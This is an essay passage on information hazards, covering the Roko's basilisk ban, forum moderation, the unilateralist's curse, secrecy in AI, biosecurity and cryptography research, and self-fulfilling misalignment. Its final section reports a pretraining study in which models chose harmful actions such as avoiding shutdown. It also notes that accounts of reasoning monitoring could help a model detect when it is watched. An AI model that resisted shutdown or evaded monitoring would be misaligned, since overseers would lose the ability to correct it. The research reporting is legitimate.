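One reader reported seeing the original post and not taking it seriously. What they called "severe mental trauma" came later, when they learned that Yudkowsky had censored the post and concluded that people whose judgement they respected must think it dangerous. They still did not believe the argument, and they attributed much of their distress to long-standing anxiety, depression and isolation. In this case the ban did some of the harm that Yudkowsky had meant it to prevent. This is only one account, but others could plausibly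 react the same way. People who cannot judge an argument themselves will look at how experts react, and a deletion with no public explanation suggests that the experts are afraid.

The ban also made it harder for frightened people to find help. Detailed refutations in the comments under Roko's post disappeared along with it. RationalWiki's editors received emails from distressed LessWrong readers who could not discuss the subject on LessWrong, and wrote the article *Roko's basilisk* partly in response. One section reassures readers and advises those who still feel anxious to talk to a therapist.

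The only figures come from a 2016 survey that asked current and former LessWrong users whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had felt anxious about it | 142 | 8.8% |
| Had felt anxious, but as a person who worries about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
| Had never felt anxious about it | 1,275 | 79.4% |

About one respondent in five had felt some anxiety about the basilisk. The respondents chose to take part, so the result may not hold for the whole community, and "any sort of anxiety" could mean anything from a bad evening to a long illness. By 2016 most of them had probably heard about the ban and read some of the press coverage, and the survey cannot separate the effects of these from that of the argument itself. It does show that the worry was more widespread than the forum's defenders usually suggested, and that most people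 in the community never felt it.

The most disturbing case came to wide attention in 2025, when *The New York Times* reported on Ziz LaSota, the central figure of a small group known as the Zizians. The authorities have linked people associated with the group to several killings. According to the newspaper, LaSota was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she described coming to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe. This is almost the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a benevolent AI punished people for doing too little. One of Yudkowsky's worries was that a variant of the idea would frighten someone, as this one did LaSota, though nothing suggests that the threat she imagined was any more real than Roko's.

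The report does not show that the basilisk caused the violence. Many thousands of people have read about it and harmed nobody, and LaSota held many other unusual beliefs. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to MIRI, pointed to a broader belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody. She said this belief is already part of the way towards doomsday cult dynamics. If she is right, removing one post could not have done much to prevent the violence.

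### Does censorship backfire?

People often cite the affair as an example of the *Streisand effect*, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people look for it. It is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 over a photograph of her house that almost nobody had seen. Yudkowsky's suppression of the post was clumsy, a danger Bostrom's 2009 draft had warned about. A friend of Roko's thought that Yudkowsky meant well and that the idea probably was harmful to most readers, but still judged that the deletion had led more people to read it. That seems right, because LessWrong's users regularly posted strange extrapolations of local ideas, and almost all of these went unnoticed.

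A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* objected to concluding from this that censorship generally backfires. When censorship works, nobody hears about it, so the known cases are nearly all failures. Suppose moderators delete 1,000 posts, and 990 vanish quietly while 10 cause an uproar. An observer who knows only about the uproars will conclude that censorship always backfires, though it did so one time in a hundred. The commenter's evidence came from Reddit, where moderators can delete a comment without telling its author, who still sees it. On Reddit's technology forum, a program removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed.

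The objection refutes the claim that censorship always fails, but it does not show that censorship usually succeeds, because the successes it relies on go unnoticed. Even the Tesla filter is known only because somebody eventually found it. LessWrong similarly describes the basilisk as an isolated and unusual incident that may not support strong conclusions.

The two sides agree on more than they seem to, since the Reddit examples all depend on secrecy. Yudkowsky removed a post that regular users had already read and discussed, and some had kept copies. He announced the removal in terms that were likely to make people curious, then kept deleting comments for years, which reminded people that there was something to find. A quiet deletion within minutes might have worked, but if a forum deletes things without telling anyone, its members cannot know what else is missing or object when a moderator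 abuses the power. Roko's friend tried to calm such fears by offering to bet $500 against $50 that Yudkowsky would not ban another topic within 20 months, leaving aside obvious cases such as spam and threats.

### LessWrong's later policy

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a user asked LessWrong's administrators to delete a post that criticised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The user called the post an information hazard. One administrator guessed that the user feared readers would lose trust in the agency, later ignore its advice and die. The administrator refused to delete the post and explained why in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies*.

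The administrator used the term more loosely than Bostrom, counting even an argument with a false conclusion as an infohazard. On this definition infohazards are everywhere, and a forum must tolerate most of them. The administrator knew of only two kinds that people working on catastrophic biological risks agreed on suppressing: designs, even rough ones, for pathogens that could kill millions of people, and information about weaknesses that an enemy could exploit now. If someone posted a plan for a pathogen that could kill 1% of humanity, the administrator would move it back to the author's private drafts, talk to the author and put them in touch with people who had thought about the problem. An author who did not care about the danger could still publish elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks highly in search engines and the administrator did not want to make the plan easy to find.

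The administrator viewed criticism of the CDC differently, because it helped readers decide how far to rely on official advice and because the agency was most likely to reform during a crisis. The administrator also thought that honest criticism of powerful institutions was the only way to build public trust in them. The charity evaluator GiveWell had faced the same objection in its early years, when it criticised charities that were saving lives, and the administrator believed that it had saved far more lives by directing donors to better charities.

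This procedure avoids Yudkowsky's worst mistakes because it begins with a private conversation and covers kinds of material that the forum can name in public without spreading it. It leaves hard cases to judgement. The administrator first wrote that LessWrong would remove advice on how to escape a quarantine, then added a note withdrawing the example, because people who give such advice often do so in protest against a government they distrust. A critic of the CDC post replied that the policy missed the point. He complained that the post contained factual errors and told people who knew nothing about the virus to stop listening to the agency, and he wanted LessWrong to hold its authors to a higher standard.

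## Secrecy in AI and biology research, and its critics

LessWrong's administrator could move a dangerous plan back to its author's private drafts but not stop the author from publishing it elsewhere. Scientists have the same problem when several laboratories have the same result, because if one publishes it, the others' restraint achieves nothing.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that people in this position will release too much, even if they all care only about the common good. The three call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

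Suppose that ten researchers know of a harmful result, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10. The chance that at least one of them publishes is therefore

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

Even if each of ten researchers rightly withholds a result 19 times out of 20, it still gets out about two times in five, because the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction is often someone who has overestimated what the item is worth.

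The same arithmetic is an argument against secrecy if each person has a veto. Suppose the result is useful, all ten must agree before anyone publishes it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again about 40%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

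Rules between these extremes do much better, as the same calculation shows.

| Votes needed to publish | Chance that a harmful result gets out | Chance that a useful result stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten | 40% | Practically zero |
| Two of ten | 9% | Practically zero |
| Six of ten | About 3 in a million | About 6 in 100,000 |
| All ten | Practically zero | 40% |

The very small failure rates in the table assume that the researchers err independently. If all ten trust the same expert, they are wrong whenever the expert is, and every rule fails 5% of the time. A vote among people who share their errors is little more reliable than one person's opinion. Independence helped Bostrom's drivers on the way to Glastonbury, because the festival needed only most of them to arrive, but it makes things worse where a single mistake settles the matter for everyone.

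The paper recommends a *principle of conformity*, which says that anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. The group can start by sharing its evidence, though sharing a dangerous result may itself do the harm. A researcher who cannot consult the others can estimate the result's value given that everyone else who knows about it has kept quiet. In the paper's model, where estimates of a result's value have a standard error of 1, a person who is the only one able to act should do so on any estimate above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two people and to 1 for each of four. People can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide, by holding a vote or by guessing how a vote would go.

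American microbiologists made a collective decision of this kind in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish's *Bioinfohazards* describes an opposite case in New Zealand, where the government refused permission to use a rabbit-killing virus for pest control, but the disease began to spread anyway in 1997. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled the virus in. The farmers stood to gain, so they may have acted more from self-interest than from honest misjudgement.

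Bostrom and colleagues admit that history offers cases against the principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others. They add that scholars in past centuries were so deferential that the curse may have helped by encouraging them to act alone, and that modern scientists are less deferential. On this view, the right amount of conformity depends on the group, and a community whose members are already afraid to speak needs less of it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the admission about history to defend acting alone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that people wrongly think the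 curse affects every kind of agent, including those who allow for their own fallibility.

### Secret research on AI safety

Some AI safety organisations withheld work as a matter of policy. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that the institute would share less and that its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described this as the policy for its research overall. One exception was a researcher who joined after an internship at OpenAI and said that his work would stay public by default.

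The AI safety company Conjecture tried to address this worry with its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covered information that might bring forward the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Some of the company's staff came from EleutherAI, a public open-source group, where they had found dangerous ideas hard to handle. Conjecture would not publish its models by default. One reader complained that the policy explained who would decide what to keep secret but gave little help with deciding whether a given idea was dangerous, or why.

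The argument for such policies is that far more people and money go into making AI more capable than into making it safe. An insight into how AI systems work may help both groups, and the larger one can use it faster. Some writers on the EA Forum and LessWrong conclude that nearly all ideas about AI should stay among trusted safety researchers.

Others in the field have tried strict secrecy and regret it. One researcher who began as a supporter came to think that it mainly prevents people from finding out that they are wrong. Someone with an apparently dangerous idea does not test it, and often does not even search the literature, because checking the novelty of an idea they will never pursue seems pointless. Several times, the researcher was told a secret and recognised a method that was already public and had produced mixed results. People who never discover that their secret is already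 public come to believe that dangerous ideas are easy to find, and so they find more of them. Journals seldom publish failures, so an apparent gap in the literature may only mean that several doctoral students tried the idea and failed.

Secrecy also affects status. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea appears both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can dispute the claim without hearing the idea. Access to secrets becomes a sign of rank, much as Kantrowitz described in government. A leader can justify a decision by citing reasons too dangerous to share, and a dishonest one can use the same excuse to keep employees from telling each other what they know about misconduct.

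A common proposal is to let a small group of trusted experts review secret ideas. This would provide some feedback, but the experts would soon have more requests than they could handle, and the group would rarely include the newcomers who make many discoveries. Einstein did his early work while employed as a patent clerk in Switzerland. If physicists had circulated their papers only among a few professors, he would not have had those papers to build on.

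The critic would still withhold an idea if it was new to the field, had no use for safety, and was backed by strong evidence that it greatly improves AI's abilities and works at scale. Requiring proof at scale goes too far, because anyone who trains a large system to test whether an idea is dangerous has to involve colleagues and, if the idea works, will have built the dangerous system they feared. A literature search carries almost no risk and would catch many of the false alarms the critic describes.

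### Biosecurity

The case for restraint is stronger in biology, where one successful misuse could start a pandemic. Crawford and colleagues point out that biosecurity researchers probably far outnumber would-be attackers and are often better educated and more inventive. A researcher who imagines a new threat in order to prevent it may therefore give attackers an idea they would not have had. Careless readers may also try an experiment without noticing the precautions in the original paper. The risk can grow after publication. Scientists put the genome of one dangerous virus online when nobody could easily build a virus from its sequence, and DNA synthesis later became cheap.

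Yet the same essay opens by criticizing how effective altruists handle information hazards. They tell newcomers to stay away from the subject unless they are already experts. When someone calls out "Info hazard!", the discussion stops, and the objector cannot explain why because the explanation might be hazardous too. Since any participant can veto a discussion this way, a group of ten people who are each slightly too nervous will often end useful discussions early. Crawford and colleagues have seen this happen even when the information was already public.

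Secrecy can also hide dangers. In 1971 a graduate student told outsiders about a gene-splicing experiment her laboratory was considering. One of them warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, of a risk the laboratory had not fully thought through. If she had kept quiet, the experiment might have gone ahead without that warning.

A later critic on the EA Forum argued that this reticence makes it harder for people to enter the field. Senior researchers disagree about what is hazardous, so beginners cannot learn a rule and instead defer to experts who do not have time to explain their reasons. Many settle on a few approved projects, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light, and hesitate to look for others. They also struggle to compare the dangers of pandemics and AI, since a serious comparison would require specific scenarios.

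Secrecy particularly handicaps advocates when they ask for public money. Powered respirators for 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so the stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year, excluding storage. A government would reasonably want to know what kind of pandemic would justify this and why cheaper masks would not do, and advocates who withhold the answers are asking officials to take their word for it. According to the critic, this secrecy has already made some people in biosecurity suspicious of effective altruists. A grantmaker replied that infohazards were only part of the problem. The grantmaker's own organisation kept quiet about much of its work to save time, protect its relations with donors and avoid bad publicity, and it could be more open about those matters without endangering anyone.

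Much of the dispute is about whom to tell. Crawford and colleagues note that telling one key researcher can bring nearly all the benefit of an idea with little of the risk. Other proposals include a written guide to what is hazardous, a trusted person whom beginners can ask, and a private forum for vetted members. Scientific journals have also agreed to screen papers for potential misuse and to seek outside advice on them. All these schemes need gatekeepers, whose mistakes are hard for outsiders to see. The guide seems the best place to start, because it can list broad categories of hazard without describing any weapon, and outsiders can criticise it.

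### Weaknesses in cryptography

In cryptography, researchers commonly give defenders time to act before publishing the details of a weakness. A dispute in December 2026 tested this practice. On 5 December, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated jointly that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to them, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

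Even an announcement without details carries some risk, because attackers learn from it that there is something to find. But people need a reason to replace an encryption system. Google and Mozilla sped up their move to stronger encryption after the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a public warning on 2 December.

The argument is mostly about the research itself. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the government had asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cited two anonymous sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused it, Anthropic since October. The sources added that the NSA was considering a right to see important findings first, and security clearances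 for people in the industry who do this kind of sensitive work.

The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued against slowing down. She supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, with time to repair them (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she argues that people trust an encryption system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so stopping the attempts removes the reason to trust it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on which products people buy.

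Many in the industry agree with her. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that leading companies and independent experts think controls would damage national security. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results.

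Goldwasser's distinction between research and disclosure holds only if the laboratories can keep their work secret. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal it. If theft is likely, a discovery is dangerous before anyone publishes it, and a pause makes more sense. Outsiders cannot judge how secure the laboratories are, so this argument is hard to check.

There are better reasons to doubt that a long pause would work. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others will too. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. Withholding the methods for a while is easier to defend, because a replacement for the weak systems already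 exists and the delay gives people time to install it.

### Writing about AI that misbehaves

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers and stories in which one does. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this material will behave the same way, an effect known as *self-fulfilling misalignment*. If they are right, even an accurate warning about AI could do harm by becoming training data.

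Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled study of the effect. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. The first version learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most material about AI removed. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI behaves badly in the third version's documents and well in the fourth's.

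Each model then answered thousands of questions by choosing between a good action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered situations like those in only one of the two sets of questions. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
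| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that extended to new situations, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. The improvement also survived the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers then instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The version with bad examples was also better than the ordinary one after assistant training, though bad examples added late in the process had a lasting effect.

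The experiment is weaker evidence against warnings about AI than it first appears. The filter removed general discussion of AI along with stories of evil machines, so the fall from 45% to 31% does not show how much the warnings alone contributed. The researchers had the resources to train each version only once, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world. The results may not hold for the much larger models that companies now sell.

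Tice and colleagues favour adding good examples over removing bad ones. Many of the good examples show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, so a model can learn about the danger and the right response together. The good examples lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points. The researchers would still filter some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is watching. Developers can do this when they choose their training data, and people who write about these risks can keep publishing.
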